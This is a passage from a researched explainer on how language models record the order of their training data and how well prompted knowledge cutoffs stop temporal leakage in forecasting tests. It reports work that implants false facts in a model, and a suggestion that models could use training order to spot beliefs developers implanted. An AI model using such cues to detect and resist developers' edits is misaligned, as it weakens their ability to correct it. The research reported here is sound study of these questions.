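The facts are details such as when 16,000 famous people from history were born and what they did. Each person has four question-and-answer pairs, making 64,000 training examples. Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced every name with an alias, a random string of letters, so that all the questions about Cleopatra became questions about "xyzab". Their model, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, had learned about Cleopatra in pretraining but not about "xyzab", so only the fine-tuning could link that string to a point in training. In a second version of the data, the aliases are phrases such as "prickly cyan mouse" and the facts are worded in thousands of different ways.

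The researchers divided the people into six groups of about 2,600. They fine-tuned the model on one group at a time, with five epochs (complete passes through the examples) per group. They then asked the model about each alias in a form not used in training, such as "What does xyzab mean?", and recorded the activations at every layer and token.

For each pair of groups, they trained a probe on 80% of the people and tested it on the other 20%. The probe is a logistic regression, which turns the activations h into a probability:

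p(later group) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))).

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The probe is tested on names it wasn't trained on, so it can't succeed by memorising which names came early. It has to rely on something the names in a group have in common. As a check, the researchers also applied the method to the model before any fine-tuning and to data with shuffled labels, and accuracy was 50% in both cases.

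### A line from the oldest group to the newest

A simpler calculation shows the order of all six groups at once. For each group k, the researchers averaged the activations over all its names to get a single point cₖ. The training-order axis is the difference between the last point and the first, averaged over two training runs and four test questions:

axis = average of (c₆ − c₁),

position of group k = (cₖ · axis) / ‖axis‖.

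In the runs used to define the axis, the first and last groups necessarily lie far apart, but the four groups between them also fell in the right order, close to a straight line. So did all six groups in two further runs with new aliases, which were not used to compute the axis. Six randomly placed groups would be in the right order only 1 time in 720. Even an axis computed from groups 5 and 6 alone ordered the four older groups correctly, though axes computed from groups 1 and 2 or groups 2 and 3 put some neighbouring groups in the wrong order.

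The lines from separate runs were roughly parallel. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that this shared direction already existed in the pretrained model, because they would expect fine-tuning to create a different one each time. But all these runs started from the same pretrained parameters, so fine-tuning could also have created a similar direction in each.

Training order accounts for only a small part of the variation in activations between names. The plane that best fits the six group averages captures 1.13% of the variance in the activations, and the groups overlap heavily on it. The probes do better than this overlap would suggest because they can weight every number in the activations separately.

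### How much the probes can tell

Groups that were next to each other in training were harder to distinguish than the first and last groups, and groups 1 and 2 were harder to distinguish than the more recent groups 5 and 6. The signal was strongest in the second half of the model's layers, at the end of the alias and at the last token of the question.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues found the same pattern in three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The probes reached about 85% accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B trained with LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. Accuracy was the same when each stage consisted of one pass through 20 different examples per person instead of five passes through four, so the effect does not depend on repeating the same sentences.

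The researchers also tested whether the model itself, rather than a probe, could report the training stage. They took a model fine-tuned on two groups of aliases in turn and trained it further to answer "Which training stage is this alias from?" with A or B. On aliases left out of this extra training, it was right 79.8% of the time. The model can therefore learn to report the stage, but the researchers do not claim that models use this information in ordinary operation. They suggest that a model might use training order to identify beliefs that developers had implanted by fine-tuning.

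Krasheninnikov and colleagues give the same figures in their 2026 ICLR conference abstract as in their 2025 preprint, about 90% for the probes and 80% for the self-reports. Both figures had already appeared in a workshop version, *Language models' activations linearly encode training-order recency*, which mainly used two groups.

The trace is tied more to the name than to the sentence. In another experiment, every person appeared in both stages but with different questions in each. For example, the birth question might come in stage 1 and the occupation question in stage 2. Probes identified the stage of a particular question only about 60% of the time. Even if a model's activations roughly indicate when it encountered a name, they may therefore contain very little information about when it learned a given fact about that person.

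### Recent, frequent or familiar

The axis could record when a name first appeared in training, when it last appeared, or something else. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned the finished model on one of the six groups again, as a seventh stage. That group moved to the recent end of the axis, so the axis does not record the time of first exposure. The groups that had originally followed the repeated group sometimes moved with it, and their order reversed.

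The amount of training also affects a group's position on the axis. When one stage lasted 15 epochs instead of five, its group moved further towards the recent end. The groups stayed in the correct order in this test, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues expect that a large enough difference would reverse the order, for example if a stage of 30 epochs came before one of three. An old name that the model has seen often could therefore have the same position as a newer one that it has seen less, so a name's position doesn't reliably show when the model learned it.

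The training-order axis also overlaps with a distinction between names the model has seen and names it has not. The researchers examined the model after each stage, when it had not yet trained on some of the groups. These unseen groups lay at the old end of the axis, followed by the seen groups from oldest to newest. The researchers then computed a second axis from the difference between a group the model had trained on and one it hadn't. This axis also put the groups in training order, although it was computed without information about the order of the seen groups.

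Earlier work had found a related signal in ordinary pretrained models. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large set of directions with only a few active at a time, and gave each direction a score:

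score = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it.

To find a general signal, they took each direction's lowest score across the four types of entity and chose the direction for which it was highest. They chose a direction for unknown entities in the same way, with the sign reversed. This direction was active on an invented player, Wilson Brown, and on "Michael Joordan", a misspelling of Michael Jordan.

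Ferrando and colleagues also showed that these directions affect behaviour. Strengthening the "unknown" direction in the smaller chat model made it refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and removing that direction from the model's parameters greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" direction made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown instead of declining. The effects were weaker in larger models. No comparable intervention has shown that models use the training-order axis.

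Training order may thus be a finer grading of the same familiarity signal, from names the model has never seen to those it saw most recently. But the two studies define their categories differently. Ferrando and colleagues call an entity unknown if the model can't recall facts about it, and the model may well have read about some of these entities.

### What survives thirty epochs of mixed data

If the axis measured only the time since the last exposure, mixing the groups should erase the differences between them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues took the model that had gone through all six stages and trained it for 30 more epochs on the examples from all groups in random order. The names kept part of their original order, but the signal for specific questions disappeared:

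| What the probe identifies | After the separate stages | After 30 mixed epochs |
|---|---|---|
| First or last group, random strings | over 90% | about 63% |
| First or last group, phrases as aliases | about 80% | about 60% |
| Stage of a specific question | about 60% | chance |

By the end, the model had seen all groups equally often and equally recently, so neither count nor last exposure can explain the 63%. The average time of all exposures is another possibility, because the first group's average remains slightly earlier than the last group's. If time runs in passes through the full data, five epochs on each group put the first and last groups 4.2 passes apart. After k mixed epochs, the gap between their averages is

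4.2 × 5 / (5 + k),

which is 2.1 passes after five mixed epochs and 0.6 after 30. Accuracy should therefore have kept falling throughout, but it stayed mostly flat after the first few epochs. The researchers also doubt this explanation for that reason. They suggest that the early stages left differences in the parameters that did not interfere with the task, so that later training had no reason to remove them. On this view, the remaining signal comes from the way the model first stored the names, and no current clock-like quantity is needed to explain it.

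### Thirteen statistics that might explain the signal

Newer names might produce larger activations or make a model more confident, and a probe could detect that instead of when the names were learned. In the model fine-tuned on two groups, the second group's activations were about 4.5% larger at the last token. But at another position, where the two groups' activations had the same average magnitude, the probe was still right about 70% of the time.

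Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this idea more broadly with 13 statistics. Six describe the activations: their length, maximum, mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis. The other seven describe the scores from which the model computes its next-token probabilities, including the maximum score and the entropy of the resulting distribution, which measures uncertainty. They divided the range of each statistic into bins and kept equal numbers of names from both groups in every combination of bins. They then trained new probes on the balanced data and compared them with probes trained on random samples of the same size.

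Compared with random sampling, balancing the activation statistics lowered accuracy at only two or three of the last ten token positions. Balancing the output statistics had a clear effect at two of the same positions. Large activations or confident next-token predictions therefore cannot account for most of the signal.

The control balanced the six statistics together and the seven together, but not all 13 at once. Six statistics with 15 bins each give 11.4 million combinations for about 12,800 training names, so many names have no counterpart in the other group and drop out. Wider bins keep more names but leave differences within each bin. More importantly, balancing works only for properties someone has thought to measure. When the researchers generated 20 continuations of each prompt and balanced measures of the continuations' uncertainty and variety, accuracy fell by several percentage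 points at most positions. Confidence may therefore explain part of the signal, and a better measure of it might explain more.

The probes might be detecting successful prediction, since a model that has recently trained on "xyzab" probably predicts the later letters of that string better than those of an older alias. Activations can contain information about how well the model predicted a token. The blog post *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions* used a linear map on the activations of Llama 3.2 1B to estimate the score that the model had given to the current token before seeing it. In the second half of the layers, except the last, the map explained over 60% of the variation in that score. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also balanced the probabilities of the preceding tokens, which made almost no difference at most positions. This is evidence against the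 successful-prediction explanation, but it is not conclusive given the limits of binning.

Other researchers already treat training order as a possible source of error in their probes. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 20 false facts in Llama 3.1 8B and looked for a probe that could tell them from true ones. They also implanted 20 true facts, so that the probe could not succeed just by recognising recently learned material. Without these true facts in its training data, the probe detected some of the more plausible false facts more easily. It may then have relied on how recently the facts were learned, or on the style of the artificial documents used to implant both sets.

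All the probe results on training order come from fine-tuning models of at most 8 billion parameters on artificial facts. Each group of names also appeared in a single block of training, whereas few facts in pretraining are grouped that way. The main evidence that the order of pretraining data has a detectable effect on models comes from the probabilities they assign to their training text.

### Likelihood as a trace of training order

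A palimpsest is a reused parchment on which the older writing is still faintly visible. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) applies the word to language models because each training text leaves a mark that later texts partly cover. In one example, a model saved after 80,000 training steps had the lowest loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on text from step 75,000, followed by text from steps 50,000, 25,000 and 5,000. Its loss was highest on text from step 100,000, which it had not yet processed. A model that had trained on the texts in a different order showed no such pattern.

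Potts and others had used this effect to test whether one model derives from another. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, took training sequences xᵢ whose position tᵢ in the original model's training they knew. They computed how probable the suspect model found each sequence and subtracted the value from an unrelated reference model, since some texts are easier to predict for any model. The test statistic is the rank correlation between this difference and the training position:

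ρ = corr( log p_suspect(xᵢ) − log p_reference(xᵢ), tᵢ ).

If the developer shuffled the data, an independent model's likelihoods can correlate with that random order only by chance, so a clear positive correlation is evidence that a model descends from the developer's. The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models and obtained p-values of at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six. They also found strong evidence that a popular 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, supposedly trained on deduplicated data, was trained on the original data.

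The trace can survive a lot of further training. Kuditipudi and colleagues could still detect the order of OLMo's first pass through its data after the model had trained on 544 billion more tokens in a new order, and after 2.3 trillion more for a later version. This resembles the lasting signal after mixed fine-tuning, but on a much larger scale and in real pretraining.

For a single text, however, the trace is extremely weak. The correlations were typically between 0.001 and 0.1. Even at 0.1, the later of two randomly chosen texts would have the higher adjusted likelihood in only about 53 of 100 pairs, compared with 50 by chance. The test works because it combines up to a million sequences. A correlation of 0.01 across a million sequences, for example, is about 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10 standard errors from zero. The test also requires a record of the training order, so it can confirm a known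 order but can hardly reconstruct an unknown one.

This weakness helps explain why researchers first missed the effect. *Pythia* (2023) tested whether text from late in training was more likely to be memorised, and found that memorised sequences were spread evenly over the run. It counted a sequence as memorised only if the model could reproduce its continuation exactly. Potts suspects that this strict criterion hid small changes in probability. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) used probabilities instead. It measured how much a Pythia model had improved on a batch since just before training on it, and subtracted the improvement on text the model never trained on. The remainder depended on the order of the data and on the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters. *Position* (2026) treats the later findings as a reversal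 of the first result.

However, models do not always memorise data better when they see it later in training. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found that a large fraction of memorisation in Pythia happens very early in pretraining.

### How the learning rate can hide the order

An experiment on OLMo 2 1B shows why the final likelihoods may carry little information about order. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the model's second pretraining stage, 50 billion tokens long, with the original data in the original order. They replaced a tiny part of the data with their own documents, choosing one by coin toss from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents. They compared the resulting model with Ai2's published one, which was trained on all the original data but none of the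 inserted documents.

Among documents that were new to the model and appeared once, training raised the average log-probability by 0.0221 per token compared with the partner document. Each token thus became about 2% more probable. The researchers tracked the effect through checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps. It was zero until the model processed the document, jumped, and then faded. Multiplying the peak by the share that survived gives almost the same final value for early and late documents:

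| When the document appeared | Peak effect per token | Share left at the end | Effect at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% | 0.018 |
| After step 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% | 0.018 |

The learning rate fell steadily to zero during this stage, so early documents changed the parameters more, but their influence had more time to fade. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so someone who looked only at the finished model could miss the forgetting. Banaei and colleagues point out that this balance depends on their learning-rate schedule, so it does not contradict the correlations found in other training runs. Krasheninnikov and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, so it would be useful to know whether their axis still orders the groups when the learning rate falls.

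Repetition affected the final likelihood much more than timing did. For research papers, the increase grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, from 0.023 for one copy to 0.159 for eight and 0.726 for 32. Papers that the researchers never inserted also became more likely, by 0.042 per token, apparently because the model had trained on so many other papers. An increase in likelihood can therefore come from training on a single copy of a text, several copies, or similar material.

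### Facts with no single learning date

In the fine-tuning experiments, every name belongs to one stage, so it is clear when the model learned it. In pretraining, a fact may appear hundreds of times from beginning to end. The invented corpus about the Charlotte Hornets' coaches has 352 pages that name James Borrego and 18 that name Charles Lee. If the developer shuffles these 370 pages, the chance that the last one names Borrego is 352 / 370, or 95%, and the chance is the same for the first. Borrego would probably be both the first and the last of the two names to appear in training, while the average position of each name would be around the middle.

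In shuffled training, how recently a model last saw a fact mostly reflects how common the fact is. Because the former coach, Borrego, is mentioned more often, even a perfect record of the last exposure would usually mark him as the newer knowledge. A signal that also grows with the amount of training, as the axis does, would favour him even more.

The first time a model can recall a fact isn't a stable marker of when it learned the fact, either. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) describes models that answer correctly at one point in training and wrongly after more data. It therefore drops the idea of a critical point of acquisition and measures recall as a function of how often the model has encountered the fact.

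Whether a fact still counts as learned can also depend on whether one measures recall or likelihood. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes models that were taught one fact and then ten others in sequence. Even after a model stopped answering questions about the first fact, it could still assign the statement of that fact a higher probability than it had originally.

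Facts that the model saw only during a short, known part of training would avoid these problems. The documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted come close, since their positions are known and one group of papers appeared four times within 1% of the run. Training probes on some of these documents and testing them on others could show whether activations record order in pretraining as they do in fine-tuning. A model trained on web crawls in chronological order would be less suitable, because a probe could succeed by detecting the period from the wording.

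## Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a date

A prompted cutoff is an instruction to answer as if the model knew nothing from after a certain date. To follow it, a model has to rely on what it has learned about each fact's date, because it has no reliable record of when it learned the fact. Training order leaves traces in activations and likelihoods, but they are too faint to serve as that record, and when the training data is shuffled, they don't correspond to calendar dates. In tests from 2025 and 2026, models could often withhold a later fact when asked for it directly, but the fact still influenced their answers to other questions.

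### Why researchers want prompted cutoffs

The main reason to tell a model to ignore what it learned after a date is to test its forecasting. A researcher who wants to know how well a model predicts elections can ask about future ones and wait for the results, or ask about past ones, whose results the model may remember. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* that the newest models can be tested on the fewest past events, because their training data runs closest to the present. If an instruction could make a model ignore everything after 1 January 2023, researchers could test it on the many questions settled since then.

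Financial backtests, which try out a strategy on past data, have the same problem. They need long periods because markets are noisy, and most of any long period lies within the model's training data. Another use is historical simulation, and *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) mentions a simulation of the Second World War that might bring in knowledge from after 1945.

Researchers call the use of information from after the assumed date temporal leakage. In one example, Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to assume that it was 11 January 2012 and asked for the exact date on which the cruise ship Costa Concordia ran aground off Italy. They suggested "I don't know" as a possible answer, but the model gave the correct date, 13 January 2012, two days after the assumed date. In another example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet "predicted" Apple's share price a year ahead to the cent.

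Some researchers try to correct for leakage instead of preventing it. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) proposes estimating how much leakage improves a model's score on questions settled before its cutoff, and adjusting the score accordingly. A model trained without later text would avoid the problem, but such models are still far smaller than the leading ones.

### Facts, word meanings and consequences

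Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested two prompts. The first tells the model to use only knowledge that was public before a given year and to assume that it never learned any later facts, "even if they seem obvious or intuitive to you now". It also asks the model to think silently and reply with only the answer. The second allows silent step-by-step reasoning but forbids any use of later events or trends.

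The researchers wrote three sets of questions, mostly with GPT-4o's help, and checked them by hand. The success rates are averages for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B:

| Test set | Questions | Example | Usual answer | Answer under the cutoff | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 675 | Is TikTok accessible in India? (before 2020) | No | Yes | 82.5% |
| Word meanings | 303 | What does "TikTok" mean? (around 2010) | A video app | The sound of a clock | 70.0% |
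| Consequences | 689 | When do the Tokyo Olympics take place? (2018) | 2021 | 2020 | 19.2% |

For facts and consequences, the model chose between two answers and succeeded if the instruction made it switch to the older one. The test of word meanings was more lenient. Another model converted each definition into a vector, and a score measured how close it was to the old meaning:

score = cos(definition, old meaning) / [cos(definition, old meaning) + cos(definition, new meaning)].

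Any increase in this score counted as a success, so a model could pass while still describing TikTok as a video app in slightly different words.

The consequences of an event are harder to suppress than the event itself, because the question doesn't mention the event that the model has to ignore. To answer whether India allows TikTok, the model only has to recognise that the ban came after the cutoff. The Olympics question doesn't mention the pandemic, so the model has to work out that the pandemic delayed the Games, that it began after 2018, and that people in 2018 expected the Games in 2020. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had to do this without writing out their reasoning.

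Models with a built-in reasoning phase did much better. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70 to 72% of the questions about consequences and OpenAI's o3 on 48 to 53%, while neither GPT-4o nor DeepSeek-V3 got above about 20%. R1 and V3 share a pretrained model, so R1's advantage is unlikely to come from knowing more dates.

The exact percentages depend heavily on the set-up. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with the same first prompt, but offered four options for questions about consequences and dropped questions that any of the tested models got wrong without a cutoff. GPT-4o's success rate was 50.5% on consequences, compared with 14.4% in the original study, and 64.7% on facts, compared with 85.5%. The gap between the two kinds of question therefore shrank from about 71 percentage points to 14.

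### Forecasts that are too accurate

A forecast has no single "old" answer to fall back on, so leakage has to show up as accuracy that a model should not have. Li and colleagues gave nine models 477 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. Of these, 201 had been settled before the cutoffs of all nine models and 276 after them. They scored each forecast with the Brier score,

(p − y)²,

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

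If an instruction to use only knowledge from before 2023 worked, the models would do equally well on the older and newer questions. The instruction closed 48% of the gap on average, with 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics, perhaps because elections and wars receive so much coverage. Human forecasters scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, so the older questions were not much easier in themselves.

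Reading the models' reasoning did little to reveal leakage. In an automated check, 98.8% of the reasoning models' explanations contained no reference to later events, yet these models had a larger remaining gap than the others. In one of the blatant exceptions, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% probability that a new country would join NATO in 2023, citing ratifications it should not have known about. More often, a model argued plausibly from historical base rates and arrived at a suspiciously accurate forecast. People have a similar difficulty, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Once they know an outcome, it seems more predictable than it was.

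Qian and colleagues found that a date in the prompt can change whether a model labels its answers as knowledge or prediction, with little effect on accuracy. In another version of their questions about US figures, the model had to state whether it already knew the outcome or was predicting it. When they added "Assume that today is" with a date before the outcome, the share of answers GPT-5 labelled as already known fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. For months within its measured knowledge, it labelled 99% of its answers as predictions, and 82% of those were right. Its accuracy for later months was 39%.

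The prompt told GPT-5 to answer as it would have on that date, but it did not explicitly forbid later knowledge, and it required the model to choose one of the listed values. Stricter wording may not stop a model from using later knowledge. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models recalled economic figures even when told to respect a historical boundary.

### A benchmark for temporal leakage

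Liu and colleagues measure leakage directly. If an answer contains claims c₁ to cₙ, its leakage is the share that became verifiable only after the cutoff:

L = (number of claims verifiable only after the cutoff) / n.

For the main results, they count an answer as leaked if it contains at least one such claim. Their benchmark has four tasks:

| Task | Queries | What counts as a leak |
|---|---|---|
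| Predict a technology company's share price a year ahead | 1,757 | A price within 3% of the real one |
| Give the exact date of an unexpected event | 304 | The correct date |
| State five facts about a Wikipedia topic | 630 | A fact in the latest version of the article but not in the one from the cutoff |
| List notable computer science papers | 98 | A paper that first appeared on or after the cutoff |

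In the first two tasks, the researchers first asked the same question without a cutoff and excluded the cases that the model got wrong, since it cannot leak what it doesn't know. They then compared several prompts. The table shows the leakage rate with a basic prompt, usually "Assume today is" followed by the date, and with an added ban on later information:

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
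|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 87% → 7% | 87% → 44% | 36% → 6% |
| Events, one week after the cutoff | 67% → 38% | 60% → 27% | 97% → 98% |
| Events, one year after the cutoff | 12% → 4% | 28% → 2% | 86% → 72% |
| Wikipedia facts | 13% → 10% | 20% → 21% | 14% → 14% |
| Papers | 82% → 86% | 66% → 81% | 78% → 77% |

No model did best on every task. Asking a model to check its own answer for knowledge from after the date was generally the most effective prompt. It cut Gemini's leakage on events one week ahead to 20%, but it did not help with Wikipedia facts.

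A low leakage rate does not always mean the answers are sensible. When GPT-4o was told not to use later information, the share prices it gave differed from analysts' forecasts by an average of $491, compared with $72 without that instruction. A few extreme guesses could account for much of the $491 average, but the model evidently avoided some of the real prices by giving absurd ones.

The rates for papers overstate the leakage, because each list has five or six titles and one that is too recent is enough to count the whole list. If each paper independently had a 35% chance of being too recent, a list of five would contain at least one with probability 1 − 0.65⁵ = 88%. Counted paper by paper, the leakage with the ban was about 34% for all three models. Liu and colleagues give 50% as the natural baseline, so the models did somewhat better than if they had ignored the cutoff.

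The Wikipedia score can also be wrong about individual facts, because editors may add them late. If a model told to ignore everything after 2012 states a fact that was public in 2010 but that editors added to the article only in 2015, the benchmark counts it as a leak.

### Recalling the cutoff before answering

Three methods from May and June 2026 reduce leakage. A model can leak less by identifying which of its knowledge is too recent, or merely by becoming more cautious whenever the prompt includes a cutoff. On many of the tests, both behaviors can score equally well.

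Asai and colleagues' method needs only a prompt. In Self-Recall, the model writes one sentence stating its cutoff before it answers. In Question-Recall, it writes one sentence about relevant events and their years. The table gives the share of questions about consequences for which the model chose the expected older answer:

| Model | Basic instruction | Step-by-step reasoning | Self-Recall | Self-Recall, then Question-Recall |
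|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 53.2% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 64.6% | 66.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 61.2% | 68.4% | 70.2% |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o's success. Asai and colleagues suspect that when the model reasons freely, it brings up the later events and then returns to its usual answer. This finding is consistent with the good results of R1 and o3, whose developers trained them to reason at length.

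Most of the improvement comes from Self-Recall, which asks for no facts or dates other than the cutoff. It probably makes the model follow the instruction more closely. Caution alone would not be enough, because the model has to choose a particular outcome. But Gao and colleagues gave these questions only two plausible options, so a model could often succeed by rejecting the answer it believes to be true and choosing the other.

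Asai and colleagues also built a test from 900 historical events, 100 from each century from the 13th to the 21st, for which Llama 3.3 had given the correct year. Each prompt set a cutoff zero to nine years before the event and asked whether an event of that name had ever occurred. The basic instruction produced the correct "No" in 72.0% of cases, and adding both recall steps raised this to 89.5%. However, "No" was always the correct answer, so a model that answered "No" whenever the prompt included a cutoff would score 100%. Adding cutoffs from after each event would identify such a model.

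### Fine-tuning on critiques

Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, argue that ordinary fine-tuning teaches the wrong thing, because the same answer can be valid for one cutoff and invalid for another. They gave GPT-5.4 a question, a cutoff and a candidate answer, and had it explain which parts of the answer came too late and give a verdict. They then fine-tuned two Qwen 2.5 models to write these critiques, minimising

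−log p(critique | question, cutoff, candidate answer).

In the test, the models answered directly, without writing a critique. Ding and colleagues used the event and Wikipedia tasks from Liu and colleagues' benchmark, with event cutoffs 1, 14 and 30 days before the event:

| Model | Leakage on events | Leakage on Wikipedia facts | Accuracy on Wikipedia facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 76.8% | 21.8% | 61.7% |
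| Same, fine-tuned on valid answers | 35.5% | 20.8% | 62.2% |
| Same, fine-tuned on critiques | 0.8% | 14.0% | 66.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, fine-tuned on critiques | 5.8% | 11.8% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.3% | 13.3% | 81.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.5% | 16.9% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.0% | 15.8% | 79.8% |

The near-zero leakage on events is weak evidence that the small model can identify knowledge from after the cutoff. Every event in the test comes after the cutoff, and the correct answer given in the critiques is "I don't know". A model that gave this reply to every question would have no leakage. The test doesn't measure how often the fine-tuned model refuses to date events from before the cutoff.

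The Wikipedia results are more informative because the model must still produce facts. Leakage fell while the share of facts supported by the older article rose. When the critiques checked only whether facts were true, leakage returned to 22.0%, so the improvement depended on the critiques about time. Caution may still have contributed to the drop in leakage. Asked about the actress Emma Watson as of January 2011, the original model mentioned her 2014 appointment as a UN Women ambassador. The fine-tuned model left it out, but its five facts included that she was 20 years old and "a British actress".

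### Steering the model's activations

*Forecasting With LLMs* (Merchant and Levy, 2026) intervened inside the model with sparse autoencoders, the method Ferrando and colleagues used to find directions for known and unknown entities. Merchant and Levy asked Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. They took an answer as a sign of time-aware reasoning if it matched the outcome the market favoured at the time, and as a sign of leakage if it matched an outcome that the market had not favoured but that later happened. They then looked for features that were more active in one group of answers than in the other.

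To steer a model, they fixed the activation z of a feature at a chosen value ν:

steered activations = reconstructed activations + (ν − z) × d,

where d is the feature's direction. They tried this on forecasts of company takeovers and of growth in the drug industry. Amplifying certain time-awareness features reduced leakage, but suppressing the features associated with leakage had no useful effect. In one example, the model had to say in October 2020 which firms the satellite company Viasat would want to buy. It named Inmarsat, the real target, in five of eight answers without steering and two of eight with it. For Microsoft in January 2021, mentions of Activision Blizzard fell from seven to three.

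The reasoning in one steered Microsoft answer shows that the model identified some later knowledge. It recalled the Activision deal, dated it to April 2022 (three months too late) and noted that nobody could have known about it in January 2021. But it also recalled that Microsoft made a failed bid for Discord in May 2021, decided that it could not know about the failure, and listed Discord as its first prediction. The takeover test checks only for the real target, so it would count this answer as free of leakage.

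Steering did not reliably change answers to the prediction-market questions themselves. Merchant and Levy suspect the model may never have learned what people expected at the time, so suppressing the real outcome leaves it without a better answer. Some other features reduced measured leakage only by confusing the model about the period in question. Strong steering also damaged the text, so Merchant and Levy limited steering to levels at which the model kept at least 90% of its performance on two general tests.

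### Missing dates or ignored instructions

A model can follow an instruction to ignore what it learned after a date only if it can date that information. Gao and colleagues suggest that missing timestamps in pretraining data may explain some failures, and that fine-tuning may never have included such instructions. However, a text without a timestamp may still state when an event happened, as shipwreck reports usually do.

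Several results suggest that the problem lies in the instruction rather than in the model's knowledge of dates. Llama 3.3 had correctly dated all 900 events in Asai and colleagues' test, yet with the basic instruction it acknowledged 28% of them under cutoffs that should have ruled them out. Gemini 1.5 Pro's failures on Liu and colleagues' event questions are even clearer evidence, because each leaked answer was a correct date later than the one in the prompt. The model only had to compare the two dates, and it did so much more often when asked to check its answer. The past tense of the question may have misled it, since asking when a ship ran aground implies that the accident has already happened.

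Ding and colleagues found less leakage when they told models to "Use only information available before" a date than when they told them to "Assume today is" that date. Leakage was also lower when the instruction came before the question rather than after it. A model's knowledge of dates is the same in each case, so the differences must come from how it handles the instruction.

Other failures look like problems with dating. To exclude a December 2016 paper under a July 2016 cutoff, a model has to know the month it appeared, but other texts often cite papers only by year. When GPT-4o checked its own lists of papers, it reported no leakage in 161 of 294 trials, although about 80% of the lists contained a paper that was too recent. One was the paper on the language model BERT, which appeared in October 2018, three months after the cutoff. Undated statements in the present tense, such as "Emma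 Watson is a UN Women ambassador", could cause similar errors in the Wikipedia task. Some errors near a cutoff are also likely because, as Khodja and colleagues found, models rarely knew exactly when a fact started or stopped being true.

Leakage rises as the cutoff approaches the event. This would happen if the model knew only roughly when events occurred, but it also happens with events that the model can date to the day, so it is ambiguous evidence of vague dating.

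To find out why a model leaks a claim from after the cutoff, researchers could remove the cutoff and ask the model when the claim became public. A correct date would suggest that the model failed to follow the instruction, while a wrong date would suggest that it didn't know when the claim became public. If the claim is a consequence of an earlier event, they would also need to ask which event it depends on. Researchers could test the effect of missing timestamps more directly by training two models on the same text, one with the dates and one without, and giving both the same cutoff.

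## Training with the date written before each text

The most direct remedy for missing dates is date conditioning, in which the developer writes each text's date before it during training. The model then learns which continuations are probable for each date. With the dates included, a 2019 page that names James Borrego as the Hornets' coach and a 2024 page that names Charles Lee no longer contradict each other. Experiments, mostly with small models trained on news or on invented facts, have found much smaller gains than the calculation for the invented Hornets corpus suggests.

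### The first full test

Dhingra and colleagues carried out the first full test in 2021. The test is now outdated, since their main model had only 737 million parameters and filled gaps in sentences instead of holding conversations, but it shows what such a comparison involves.

They started from T5, a Google model pretrained on web text from April 2019, and took a million news articles from each year from 2010 to 2020. Software had found each article's date in its address or its HTML. They trained on the articles up to 2018 and kept the last two years for testing. In each sentence they hid a name or a date, and the model had to supply it:

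| Year given | Text with a gap | Missing words |
|---|---|---|
| year: 2017 | … the _X_ election could hit euro | French |
| year: 2012 | Cristiano Ronaldo plays for _X_ | Real Madrid |
| year: 2019 | Cristiano Ronaldo plays for _X_ | Juventus FC |

The year is ordinary text at the start of the input. Training therefore maximises

log p(missing words | year, rest of the sentence),

and the model needs no other change.

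The two Ronaldo sentences come from TempLAMA, a set of 50,310 questions built from Wikidata. The questions cover nine relations, such as a person's employer or a team's head coach, and each appears once for every year its answer was true. The models practised the format on a small share of the questions. The people and organisations in the practice questions did not appear in the test, so a model had to have learned the tested facts from the news or from its original pretraining.

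The researchers compared three set-ups. One model trained on the shuffled articles without years, and another on the same articles with the year in front. The third set-up consisted of nine separate models, one for each year, with each question going to the model for its year. The scores are F1, the measure of shared words that Zhao and colleagues also used:

| Set-up | Parameters | TempLAMA, 2010–18 | TempLAMA, 2019–20 | News, 2010–18 | News, 2019–20 |
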